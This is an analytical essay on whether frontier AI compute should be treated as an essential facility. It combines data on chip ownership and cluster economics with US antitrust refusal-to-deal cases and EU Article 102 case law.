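# Should Frontier Compute Be Regulated as an Essential Facility?

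## What frontier compute is and who controls it

Frontier compute is the hardware needed to train or run AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It consists of very large numbers of specialised chips, the data centres that house and power them, and the networks that connect them. A few companies own most of it. American and European law has sometimes required the owners of railway terminals, telephone networks, gas pipelines and power lines to let others, including rivals, use them, and one proposal is to do the same for frontier compute. Supporters often call compute an "essential facility", an antitrust term for an input that a monopolist controls and could feasibly share, and that its rivals need but cannot reasonably duplicate.

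### From chip to model

The supply chain starts with the designers of accelerators, the chips built for AI arithmetic. Nvidia shipped about 65.5% of the computing power that the main chip suppliers delivered in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google came second with just over a fifth, through its own accelerator, the TPU. AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei supplied the rest. Most of these companies outsource manufacturing, chiefly to TSMC in Taiwan, and accelerators also need high-speed memory from a small number of suppliers. Server makers then build the chips into machines, which data centre operators install, power and cool.

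A cloud provider rents out computing capacity. Some customers rent a few chips by the hour, while a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic contracts for whole buildings for several years. The developer trains a model and sells access to it, often through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The power supply, the building, the chips and the computing service can each have a different owner, as Global Data Center Hub's *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (2026) points out, but news reports tend to name only one company.

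Someone can refuse access at each of these points. Nvidia can fill other buyers' orders first. TSMC can decline to reserve production for a new chip designer, a utility can delay a grid connection, and a government can forbid an export. A cloud provider can turn a customer away, quote a prohibitive price or promise the capacity exclusively to someone else. A developer can cut a company off from its API. The OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a background note for competition authorities, covers the chain from chip suppliers to cloud services and finds that high barriers to entry often leave only a few suppliers at each level.

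Most of the argument about essential facilities concerns the cloud stage, where the owners of working clusters decide who gets access and some compete with their own customers. The shortage may start earlier in the supply chain. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes tight supplies of both accelerators and memory. A duty to serve would not enable a cloud provider to rent out chips it has not yet received.

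### Why the chips must sit together

A cluster is a set of accelerators connected by a fast network so that they can work on one job. For a large training run, the network matters as much as the number of accelerators. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in a long series of small steps. In each step, the accelerators process different batches of data, compute how the parameters should change, and combine their results before the next step begins. A frontier model is also too big for one accelerator's memory, so the accelerators that hold its parts have to exchange intermediate results within every step, and one slow link delays all the others.

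Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and the correction to each takes two bytes, so a full set of corrections is two terabytes. An office connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours to send that, and a training run repeats the exchange many thousands of times. Inside a cluster, each accelerator sends only part of the data, over links hundreds of times as fast, and the exchange takes seconds or less. Thousands of accelerators scattered across a hundred offices could have the same nominal computing power as a cluster, but they would spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

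A training cluster can span several buildings. Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres with fast links between them, and researchers have developed methods that synchronise less often, though these are less efficient. A newcomer still cannot assemble such a cluster from whatever spare chips it can find.

Because accelerators differ so much, amounts of compute are usually compared in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU rates about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed and leaves out much else that affects performance in practice. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*,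 Epoch AI's Jason Li found that capacity for serving AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power by the 8-bit measure grew only 2.6-fold.

The Colossus 1 site in Memphis held the record for a single data centre in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months. Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI has listed as the largest known, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, with capital costs of $35 billion. No fixed number of chips therefore marks the frontier, and a cluster that qualified in 2024 would be modest now. Epoch AI also lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If 100,000 H100s ran at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, that run would take them nearly five months.

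Serving a trained model to users, or inference, is much easier to divide. One copy of a model fits on a small group of accelerators, and one user's request does not depend on another's, so a company can run a thousand copies across many sites. Developers have therefore started looking for smaller sites. ServerNews' *Anthropic и OpenAI переключились на аренду небольших ИИ ЦОД* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's interest in sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, in addition to their deals for hundreds of megawatts or more. At New Carlisle's density, a site of that size would hold roughly 13,000 to 19,000 H100-equivalents.

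A company that only wants to serve a model can thus combine capacity from several suppliers, so one refusal need not stop it. Training at the frontier requires a large block of connected chips for months, which far fewer suppliers can offer. But final training runs use only part of even a leading developer's compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments.

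### Owners and users

Five hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. (An Epoch AI newsletter item gives lower figures of about two-thirds and 60%.) Epoch AI had not finalised its data for early 2026 when it made the comparison. Google alone had around five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Outside the five, the most important owners are probably the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. There are dozens of them, and CoreWeave is the largest.

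These figures are estimates, because nobody publishes a register of chips. Epoch AI starts from the revenue that chip companies report and estimates how many chips it represents. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half between companies using financial analysts' estimates, most of them from 2024, and checks the result against what Microsoft and Meta spend on equipment. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to Google and Amazon. The total for the five companies is more certain than the split among them, because the total is based on Nvidia's statements. The estimate of Oracle's share before 2025 has very little evidence behind it.

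Use looks different from ownership. OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In September 2026 the group published estimates for each of the five, again for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range | Whose chips |
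|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly Meta's |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

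The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's running chips depends on how quickly owners install them. Suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, Epoch AI estimates, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%. The five developers therefore probably, but not certainly, used less than half.

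The rows vary a lot in quality. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts into chips using Nvidia's sales mix; a separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives nearly the same result. The Anthropic figure relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which is weaker evidence because the two companies are rivals. For Google DeepMind, the strongest evidence is a statement by Alphabet's finance chief that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. How much of each half served DeepMind's work is largely guesswork, as is Meta's split between frontier models and the systems that rank posts and advertisements.

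Two of the three biggest users own almost none of the compute they use and get access to it by contract, on a huge scale. More than half of the world's AI compute was probably used for other things, such as recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, image generation, biology and robotics. A would-be entrant may be unable to find a cluster even though most compute does not serve the leading developers, which makes it harder to say exactly which facility would be essential.

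Compute is shifting, mostly towards the leading AI companies. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against a reported $6.8 billion on cloud compute in the whole of 2025. World supply is also growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20% of the world's compute and kept outgrowing the world's stock at that rate, they would use 40% within two and a half years and about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration and doubts that such growth can last.

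The distinction between owners and customers is also becoming less clear. Anthropic was in early talks to lease up to a gigawatt directly from a data centre developer to help reduce its reliance on cloud providers, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*. SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. A company that would have benefited from an access rule in 2025 might be bound by it a few years later.

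### The economics of a cluster

The fixed cost is very high. New Carlisle's is $35 billion, or about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, and the owner must commit most of the money before the site earns anything. Unlike bridges or pipelines, clusters come in many sizes, so a newcomer can buy a small one, but it cannot train a frontier model on it in a reasonable time.

Several owners are also vertically integrated, meaning that the same company owns an input and a business that uses it. Google is the clearest case because it designs accelerators, sells cloud services, and owns both data centres and a frontier developer. Integration saves Google money because it doesn't pay a cloud provider's margin. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of computing on Google's TPUs may cost Google less than half of what an outsider pays to rent comparable Nvidia chips. If a regulator had to set a fair price for outsiders,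 it would have to decide whether they should share in that saving.

Integration also gives an owner a reason to favour its affiliates, the businesses it owns or is tied to by investment. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* notes that integration can bring efficiencies but also risks shutting out rivals. Partnerships between cloud providers and developers can raise the same concern without full ownership. Drawing on a 2025 staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, the OECD notes that these partnerships give cloud providers sensitive technical and business information that others lack, and that exclusive terms could keep rivals from compute. None of this proves that owners refuse to supply rivals, and Google rents a great deal of capacity to Anthropic, one of the main competitors of its own AI lab, DeepMind.

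Accelerators lose value quickly. Epoch AI estimates that computing per dollar improves by about 30% a year, so a four-year-old chip competes with new ones that offer nearly three times as much computing for the money. By the end of 2025, Blackwell chips had largely replaced the H100 in Nvidia's sales, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A one-year rental of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. Prices can also rise when demand exceeds supply, as in the first months of 2026, when the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30%. Still, an owner has only a few years to earn its money back. A railway terminal can serve for a century, so a five-year dispute over access can end without the terminal becoming obsolete.

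Finally, compute is rivalrous, meaning that only one customer can use a chip at a time. When Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, for example, DeepMind cannot use them. By contrast, copying a trained model to a second user takes nothing from the first, and an uncongested telephone network can carry another call at almost no cost. Compute clusters are busy, so they have no such spare capacity. Demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows three- to fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* for June 2026, which stresses that the two are hard to compare. Under those conditions, a law that gives one company access takes it from another, at least until someone builds more.

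### Three claims in one phrase

"Compute is an essential facility" can mean that antitrust law already requires the owners to share it. Whether that is true depends on what courts have held and on whether an individual company has monopoly power, whether the rival it excluded had an alternative, and whether sharing was practical. The 71% figure supports this claim less than it seems to, because it combines the shares of five companies that also compete with each other, and the largest has about a quarter.

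Calling frontier compute an essential facility can also mean that a legislature should impose a duty to serve. The legislature can bind a whole class of companies because it expects the public to gain, without first finding a monopolist or a violation. The case for such a law depends on who would get the scarce chips, who would lose them, and whether owners would keep building. That case could hold even if the antitrust claim failed in court, but it would not show that any cloud provider has broken existing law.

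"Essential" also has an everyday sense, in which compute is critical infrastructure because hospitals, banks and government offices would suffer if it stopped. The evidence for this concerns how much society depends on compute and where it is located. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, which matters to any country whose public services run on it. The natural remedies are backup capacity, physical security, supply guarantees and perhaps some publicly owned compute, but not a right of access for rivals. Governments protect dams as critical infrastructure without letting a second company run the turbines, and each additional tenant in a data centre is another security concern. Society's reliance on AI does not establish, without further argument, that a start-up has a right to use 50,000 of Microsoft's accelerators.

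## Essential facilities in American antitrust law

By default, American antitrust law lets a company choose its customers and turn one away simply because the two compete. Anyone who argues that the law already gives rivals a right to frontier compute must overcome this rule. The U.S. Supreme Court stated the rule in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919) but limited it to companies with no purpose of creating or maintaining a monopoly, a qualification that later quotations tend to omit. The essential facilities doctrine is one attempt to define when a monopolist's refusal falls outside the rule.

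Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and Section 2 prohibits monopolising a market or attempting to. A company can have a monopoly without breaking either section. The plaintiff must also show that the company gained or kept it through anticompetitive conduct, and not through a better product, business skill or luck. In a refusal-to-deal case, the parties dispute whether turning a rival away counts as such conduct. A Justice Department report on Section 2 separately treats conditional refusals, in which a supplier deals only with customers who accept exclusivity or buy a second product. Suppliers that impose these conditions face different and usually less forgiving rules.

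### Four cases that favoured access

In the Supreme Court's *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the facility was every practical railway route across the Mississippi at St. Louis. Twenty-four railroads converged on the city and none ran through it, so traffic had to cross by one of two bridges or a ferry and use the short connecting lines at each end. Fourteen of the railroads had bought all three crossings and their connecting lines through a jointly owned company. Their lawyers conceded that another crossing would cost too much for any one railroad to build.

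Outsiders could use the crossings at the same charges as the owners, but they had no enforceable right to do so, and any single owner could veto a newcomer. The company also put a special charge on short-haul freight crossing the river. The Court found that the combination violated both sections of the Act. The government wanted a break-up, but the Court gave the owners a chance to reorganise first. They had to admit any present or future railroad to joint ownership on equal terms, and let railroads that did not want to become owners use the system on terms as close as possible to the owners' own. If they failed to produce an acceptable plan, the trial court would separate the three systems.

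Unlike *Terminal Railroad*, which concerned a group of companies acting together, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) concerned a single company. Otter Tail sold electricity at retail in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas and owned the transmission lines that served most of them. When its local franchises expired, some towns wanted to run their own distribution systems. Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to "wheel" power, meaning to carry electricity that a town had bought elsewhere. The appeals decision in *Towns of Alexandria Minnesota v. Federal Power Commission* recounts that the village of Elbow Lake voted for its own system in 1966 and eventually built a generating plant because it could get power no other way. The Supreme Court held that Otter Tail had violated Section 2 by using its control of transmission to protect its retail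 monopoly. An injunction required it to sell wholesale power to the towns and to wheel power for them.

Neither decision rested on a doctrine called "essential facilities". A federal appeals court first relied on the doctrine by name in 1977, in a dispute over a football stadium in Washington. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, gave the doctrine its standard formulation in *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983). MCI had built a microwave network to compete with AT&T in long-distance service for businesses. The network could carry a call between cities but could not reach the customer's office without AT&T's local lines. AT&T refused to provide the connections MCI needed for two services that used local switches. A trial court ordered AT&T to provide them, but a higher court reversed that order in April 1974. The next day AT&T told its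 local companies to cut off MCI's customers on 24 hours' notice, although a ruling from the industry's regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), was imminent.

The Seventh Circuit listed four elements that a plaintiff must prove:

1. "control of the essential facility by a monopolist". AT&T had complete control of the local lines that MCI required.
2. "a competitor's inability practically or reasonably to duplicate the essential facility". MCI would have had to lay millions of miles of cable to homes and businesses, and regulators would not have authorised such wasteful duplication.
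3. "the denial of the use of the facility to a competitor". AT&T did not dispute that it had refused. It argued that the FCC had never authorised MCI to receive these connections.
4. "the feasibility of providing the facility". AT&T showed no legitimate technical or business reason for refusing. When the FCC ordered the connections, AT&T supplied them within ten days.

The fourth element allows a defence. The Seventh Circuit cited an older case in which lack of space could justify exclusion from a market building, and noted that MCI had not asked for preferential treatment or for AT&T to give up its own use of the lines. The jury had awarded $600 million, which the trial judge tripled to $1.8 billion as the law requires. The Seventh Circuit upheld liability for the refused connections but rejected some of MCI's other charges. Because the jury had awarded a single sum for all the charges,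 the court ordered a new trial on damages.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985) is unusual because the "facility" was a ski pass. One company owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains, a smaller rival owned the fourth, and for years they had sold a joint six-day ticket. The larger company demanded a bigger share of the revenue, then cancelled the ticket. When the rival tried to put together its own package, the larger company refused to sell it lift tickets, even at what was in effect full retail price. The rival's market share fell steadily. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a jury verdict under Section 2, stressing that the larger company had offered no efficiency justification. The rival received treble damages, and the trial court issued an injunction covering a joint four-area ticket. The appeals court had also called the all-Aspen ticket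 an essential facility, but the Supreme Court found it unnecessary to consider that argument.

### *Trinko* and the price squeeze

The retreat came with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors. In 1999, Verizon's system for handling competitors' orders failed. It paid the Treasury $3 million in a settlement with the FCC and owed competitors another $10 million under New York's orders. The day after the FCC settlement, a law firm that bought local telephone service from AT&T, a Verizon rival, sued Verizon under the Sherman Act, alleging that it had served rivals badly on purpose.

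The Court ruled for Verizon and defended the general right to refuse to share. A company may have earned its monopoly by building something valuable, and an order to share what it built may discourage both the company and its rivals from investing. A court that orders sharing also has to set the price, quantity and other terms, work for which judges are "ill suited". Finally, requiring competitors to negotiate may help them collude. The point about investment is a prediction that the Court did not test, since the opinion contains no evidence on how much investment earlier sharing orders had discouraged.

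The justices placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. The ski company had voluntarily sold the joint ticket for years, presumably at a profit, and then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at retail price, which suggested it was giving up money now to weaken that rival. Verizon had never dealt with its rivals voluntarily, so its reluctance to lease lines at a regulated, cost-based price revealed little about its motives. The rivals also wanted parts of the network that Verizon sold to nobody else and could not supply until new systems were built. In the earlier cases, by contrast, Otter Tail already carried power for other customers, and AT&T already supplied local connections to Western Union. Cloud providers likewise already rent out accelerators.

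The Court said that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need "either to recognize it or to repudiate it". It reasoned that even if the doctrine were good law, it would apply only where a rival had no access, and the 1996 Act already provided access. The Court added that antitrust enforcement adds little where a regulator can deter and remedy the same harm. Here, two agencies had investigated and imposed penalties before the plaintiff sued.

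*Trinko* left open whether a monopolist that does supply its rivals can charge them so much that they cannot survive, which lawyers call a price squeeze. Suppose a company sells broadband to households for $35 a month and leases the underlying line to rivals for $30. A rival with $8 of other costs loses $3 a month on every customer. The owner also has $8 of other costs, but the line costs it only $20, so it makes $7. An equally efficient rival therefore fails even though the owner's retail price is well above its own cost.

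Independent internet providers brought roughly this complaint against AT&T in *Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. linkLine Communications* (2009), and the Supreme Court rejected it. AT&T had no antitrust duty to lease the lines, so it could set the wholesale price as it liked. Its retail price was also lawful unless it was predatory, meaning below cost with a realistic prospect of recovering the losses later. The plaintiffs could not combine two lawful prices into a violation. The rival in the example therefore has no claim over either the wholesale or the retail price. Antitrust law does little to help a rival get access unless the rival first establishes a duty to deal, because courts will not otherwise review the price of access.

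### What a plaintiff must prove now

Some of refusal-to-deal law survives, though the lower courts disagree about how much. Daniel Shulman (2010) had asked in the subtitle of *Refusals to Deal* whether anything was left of it. In 2020 the Seventh Circuit allowed Viamedia, which sold advertising for cable companies, to pursue a claim that Comcast had cut it off from the exchanges where cable advertising is traded. Comcast argued that *Trinko* had ended duty-to-deal claims. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (Kanter, 2026), a set of slides by the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, highlights the court's answer that the Supreme Court had said the opposite in *Trinko* itself. Michael Kades, a deputy assistant attorney general, likewise argued in a speech that *Trinko* and refusal-to-deal law were less powerful than some defence lawyers claimed.

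Plaintiffs' other recent victories mostly involve more than a refusal to deal. In 2023 the Tenth Circuit revived a case in which a manufacturer had allegedly threatened to stop supplying distributors who bought from its new competitor. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit let a power-plant developer, NTE, go to trial against Duke Energy over a combination of tactics that included ending an agreement to connect NTE's plant to the grid. The parties have since settled, according to Law360's *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions* (2026). These rulings help plaintiffs who can point to threats, exclusivity or a wider campaign much more than they help those who allege only a refusal.

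The most useful recent ruling for a compute case is probably the Ninth Circuit's January 2026 decision in *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* The court covers California and most of the West, so it hears many technology cases, and it still treats the essential facilities doctrine as a separate basis for liability. AliveCor had made an Apple Watch feature that detected irregular heart rhythms using data from one of Apple's heart-rate algorithms. In 2018 Apple switched to a new algorithm, stopped sharing the old one's data and launched its own irregular-rhythm feature, and AliveCor's product stopped working reliably. AliveCor had internal documents showing that Apple recognised the harm to competitors' features, and Apple did not contest on appeal that it had monopoly power over such apps on the watch.

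AliveCor still lost in the Ninth Circuit, which treated the case as a refusal to deal, although AliveCor had described it as a harmful product change. AliveCor did not argue that the *Aspen Skiing* exception applied, so it had to rely on essential facilities. That claim failed because Apple's own feature did not use the old data either. It used different readings, which Apple shared with outside developers. AliveCor replied that those readings only allowed a worse product than Apple's. The court answered that the doctrine entitles a rival to what it needs to compete, not to whatever would let it build a better product than the monopolist's.

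CoStar, a commercial property data company, argued to the Supreme Court that the Ninth Circuit had been too lenient in another case and lets plaintiffs escape *Trinko* by calling a refusal to deal something else. Its opponent, CREXi, denied that the Ninth Circuit had held this. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mealey's, *Supreme Court Won't Consider Revival Of Antitrust Claims To Copyright Row*, 2026). That decision endorses neither reading, but *AliveCor* makes CoStar's hard to believe, at least as a general description of the Ninth Circuit.

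A company that wants a court to order access must first prove monopoly power in a properly defined market. It then has two possible routes. The *Aspen Skiing* route requires evidence that the monopolist gave up short-term profit to harm a rival, typically by ending a profitable voluntary arrangement. The essential facilities route requires the four *MCI* elements and proof that the plaintiff cannot get the input, or an adequate equivalent, elsewhere. The Ninth Circuit accepts either route, but courts elsewhere may not accept the essential facilities route because the Supreme Court never has.

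Creighton and Jacobson (2012) object to the weight that courts now place on a previous course of dealing. They argue that *Aspen Skiing* went from a foundational case to an outlier, and that the distinction drawn from it fits neither precedent nor sound policy. They seem right about the incentive. A monopolist that never supplies rivals faces less legal risk than one that supplies them for a while and then stops, so a careful lawyer would advise against starting. The distinction also fits *Otter Tail* badly, because the company had never sold wholesale power to Elbow Lake. In *Trinko*, the Court reconciled the distinction with *Otter Tail* by pointing to the company's other transmission customers, but that is a different test.

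### Areeda, Guggenberger and Hovenkamp

The Supreme Court took much of its scepticism from *Essential Facilities: An Epithet in Need of Limiting Principles*, a 1989 paper by the Harvard antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda. He thought that courts were applying a label without a principle for deciding when sharing was justified. In a passage that the Supreme Court quoted with approval in *Trinko*, Areeda wrote that no court should order dealing that it cannot "explain or adequately and reasonably supervise". If access would require the daily control that a regulatory agency exercises, he wanted courts to treat the problem as one that antitrust law cannot fix.

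The older cases give him a good deal of support. In the four discussed here, no court had to invent an access price and keep revising it. The *Terminal Railroad* decree left railway rates to the Interstate Commerce Commission, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 1924 dispute over charges, though the parties had returned to court in 1915 to have the decree explained and modified. The court in Minnesota was still administering the Otter Tail judgment more than six years after issuing it, when it had to decide in *United States v. Otter Tail Power Co* (1978) whether the company could pursue a particular lawsuit. In *MCI*, the FCC had already ordered the connections, which left only the damages. In *Aspen Skiing*, the court could work from a retail price.

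But together, Areeda's argument and the Court's point about regulators leave the doctrine very little room. Antitrust law is unnecessary if an agency can compel access, and a court cannot supervise the terms of access if there is no agency. *Otter Tail* falls between these two situations because the Federal Power Commission regulated wholesale electricity rates but could not order wheeling. Few industries have a regulator with that combination of powers, so in the others a legislature would have to require access.

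Nikolas Guggenberger argues in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy* (2021) that courts gave up on the doctrine too readily. He thinks its main use now is against online platforms that control access to customers, and that critics exaggerate how hard it is to administer while neglecting the alternatives. He also attacks the single monopoly profit theorem, which did much to discredit the doctrine. Suppose customers will pay $100 for a product that costs rivals $40 to make, not counting one input. A monopolist that owns the input can charge rivals $60 for it and collect the entire profit, so it gains nothing by driving them out. On this theory, a monopolist that refuses to supply rivals probably has an efficient reason.

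Guggenberger calls the theorem an exception that courts have turned into a rule, and the cases mostly support him. Regulators controlled AT&T's and Otter Tail's prices, so neither could collect its full monopoly profit through the price of access. The St. Louis terminal company set its charges to cover its costs, and its owners stood to gain from an advantage over other railroads. But the owners in these cases had an unusual reason to exclude rivals, which weakens his larger argument. An unregulated platform or cloud provider can set its own price. It may still want to exclude a customer that could grow into a rival for its main business, but a plaintiff would have to prove that.

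Critics also say that compulsory access entrenches monopoly by making rivals dependent on the owner. *MCI* is a fair counterexample, since MCI used AT&T's local lines to build a competing long-distance network. *AliveCor* is less encouraging for Guggenberger, because the plaintiff had a digital product and sued in a circuit that accepts the doctrine, but still lost before trial. Its facts were weak, though. A rival that needed the same data as Apple's own feature and could not get it would have had a better case.

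Erik Hovenkamp (2022), in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, argues that both camps are wrong to apply one standard to all refusals to deal. His example is a company with the only satellites that can deliver fast internet to rural homes. If the company refuses to let others use the satellites to sell competing internet service, Hovenkamp calls this a primary refusal, because it protects the company's original market. If the company also sells internet telephone calls and blocks rival calling services from its network, that is a secondary refusal, because it uses the satellite monopoly to exclude competitors from a neighbouring market.

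He would leave primary refusals alone unless another body of law, such as patent or regulatory law, denied the owner the right to exclude. The satellites were expensive, and a company that expected to share them with direct competitors might never have launched them. Secondary refusals resemble tying, where a monopolist makes customers take a second product with the first, and he would judge them similarly, by asking how much of the second market the refusal closes to rivals. The owner would keep its original monopoly even if it had to deal with those rivals, so the threat to investment is smaller.

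Hovenkamp's approach explains some of the case law better than the courts have. Verizon's rivals wanted its local network to sell local telephone service, so *Trinko* is a primary case. MCI wanted AT&T's local network to sell long-distance service, so *MCI* is a secondary one. Under this approach, the two results are consistent. *Aspen Skiing* is harder to place. The two companies competed directly for skiers, so the refusal looks primary, yet the rival won. Perhaps it should have, since the larger company only had to resume selling a ticket it had sold for years, and it is hard to see what investment that would have discouraged.

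*AliveCor* presents the opposite difficulty. Apple's watch and the heart-rhythm apps were in separate markets, which suggests a secondary refusal, but the Ninth Circuit cited Hovenkamp's article against AliveCor. Hovenkamp argues there that the comparison with tying fails when a rival asks the monopolist to help it build a product it could not build alone. The blocked calling services in his satellite example already work and need only a route to their customers. AliveCor needed Apple's data to build its product, much as a developer needs accelerators to train a model.

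## Refusal of access in European competition law

In the European Union, a dominant company's refusal to give a rival access falls under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position where the abuse may affect trade between member states. Dominance itself is lawful, but a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition, so it can break the law by doing what smaller companies may do freely. The European Commission and national competition authorities both enforce the article. A national court can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret it, but the national court still decides the case. The three most important judgments on access, *Bronner*, *Android Auto* and *Lukoil*, all arose from such questions.

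A company is dominant if it can behave, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), a market share of 50% or more over a sustained period is normally enough by itself to show dominance. The Commission thinks dominance unlikely below 40%, though still possible if customers depend on the company or its competitors face serious capacity limits. A high share is weaker evidence in a fast-growing market with short innovation cycles, because it may not last. Several companies can also be dominant together, but only if structural or contractual links or tacit coordination unite them.

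### *Bronner*

The strict European test for refusals comes from the Court of Justice's judgment in *Oscar Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, a daily newspaper with 3.6% of Austrian circulation. Its rival Mediaprint published two dailies with a combined 46.8% and ran the country's only nationwide early-morning home-delivery scheme. Oscar Bronner wanted Mediaprint to deliver *Der Standard* for a reasonable payment. It argued that the post came too late in the morning and that it had too few subscribers to run its own scheme at a profit. Mediaprint replied that it had invested heavily in the scheme, that carrying every Austrian newspaper would exceed the scheme's capacity, and that dominance did not oblige it to subsidise competitors.

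The Court held that Mediaprint's refusal could be an abuse only if it met all of these conditions:

- The refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access.
- The refusal had no objective justification.
- The service was indispensable to that company's business, because it had no actual or potential substitute.

The claim in Oscar Bronner failed because access to the home-delivery scheme was not indispensable. Publishers could and did sell newspapers by post, in shops and at kiosks, and the Court thought it irrelevant that these methods might be less advantageous. It also saw no technical, legal or economic obstacle making it impossible, or even unreasonably difficult, for other publishers to set up a second nationwide scheme, alone or together.

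Oscar Bronner's small size did not help its case. The Court required proof, at the very least, that a second scheme would be unviable for newspapers with a circulation comparable to those in the existing scheme. Suppose a nationwide scheme costs €20 million a year and each subscriber brings in €50. A publisher with 30,000 subscribers would collect €1.5 million and could not run one. A publisher with 500,000 would collect €25 million and make a profit. The test is based on the larger publisher, so the existing scheme is not indispensable, even though the smaller publisher has too few subscribers to fund its own.

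If the *Bronner* test did not assume an applicant of about the incumbent's size, a company with fewer customers would have a stronger claim to its rival's facilities. The assumption was not absurd in Austria, since the other dailies together had about 53% of circulation and could in principle have matched Mediaprint's volume. But the rule is hard on newcomers, because a publisher might need early-morning delivery to become large, and the test does not take that into account.

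### Patents, copyright and trade secrets

The Court adapted these conditions from *Magill* (1995), a copyright case. Broadcasters had refused to license their weekly programme listings to a publisher that wanted to produce a general television guide. A refusal to license is not an abuse in itself, but the Court found exceptional circumstances. Nobody could produce the guide without the listings, the refusal had no objective justification, and it was likely to exclude all competition in television guides. It also prevented a new product for which there was potential demand. The Court dropped this last condition in *Bronner*, and it still applies only to intellectual property.

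*IMS Health* (2004) concerned a copyrighted structure for reporting regional sales of medicines in Germany. The Court ruled out claims by applicants that essentially want to duplicate what the owner already sells. *Refusal to Deal in the European Union* (Kloub and Daïnesi Signoret, 2024) treats this condition as an addition to the *Bronner* test. Never having sold the input is no defence for the owner, because a potential or hypothetical market for it is enough. In *Trinko*, by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court counted in Verizon's favour the fact that it had not sold the disputed network elements to anyone else.

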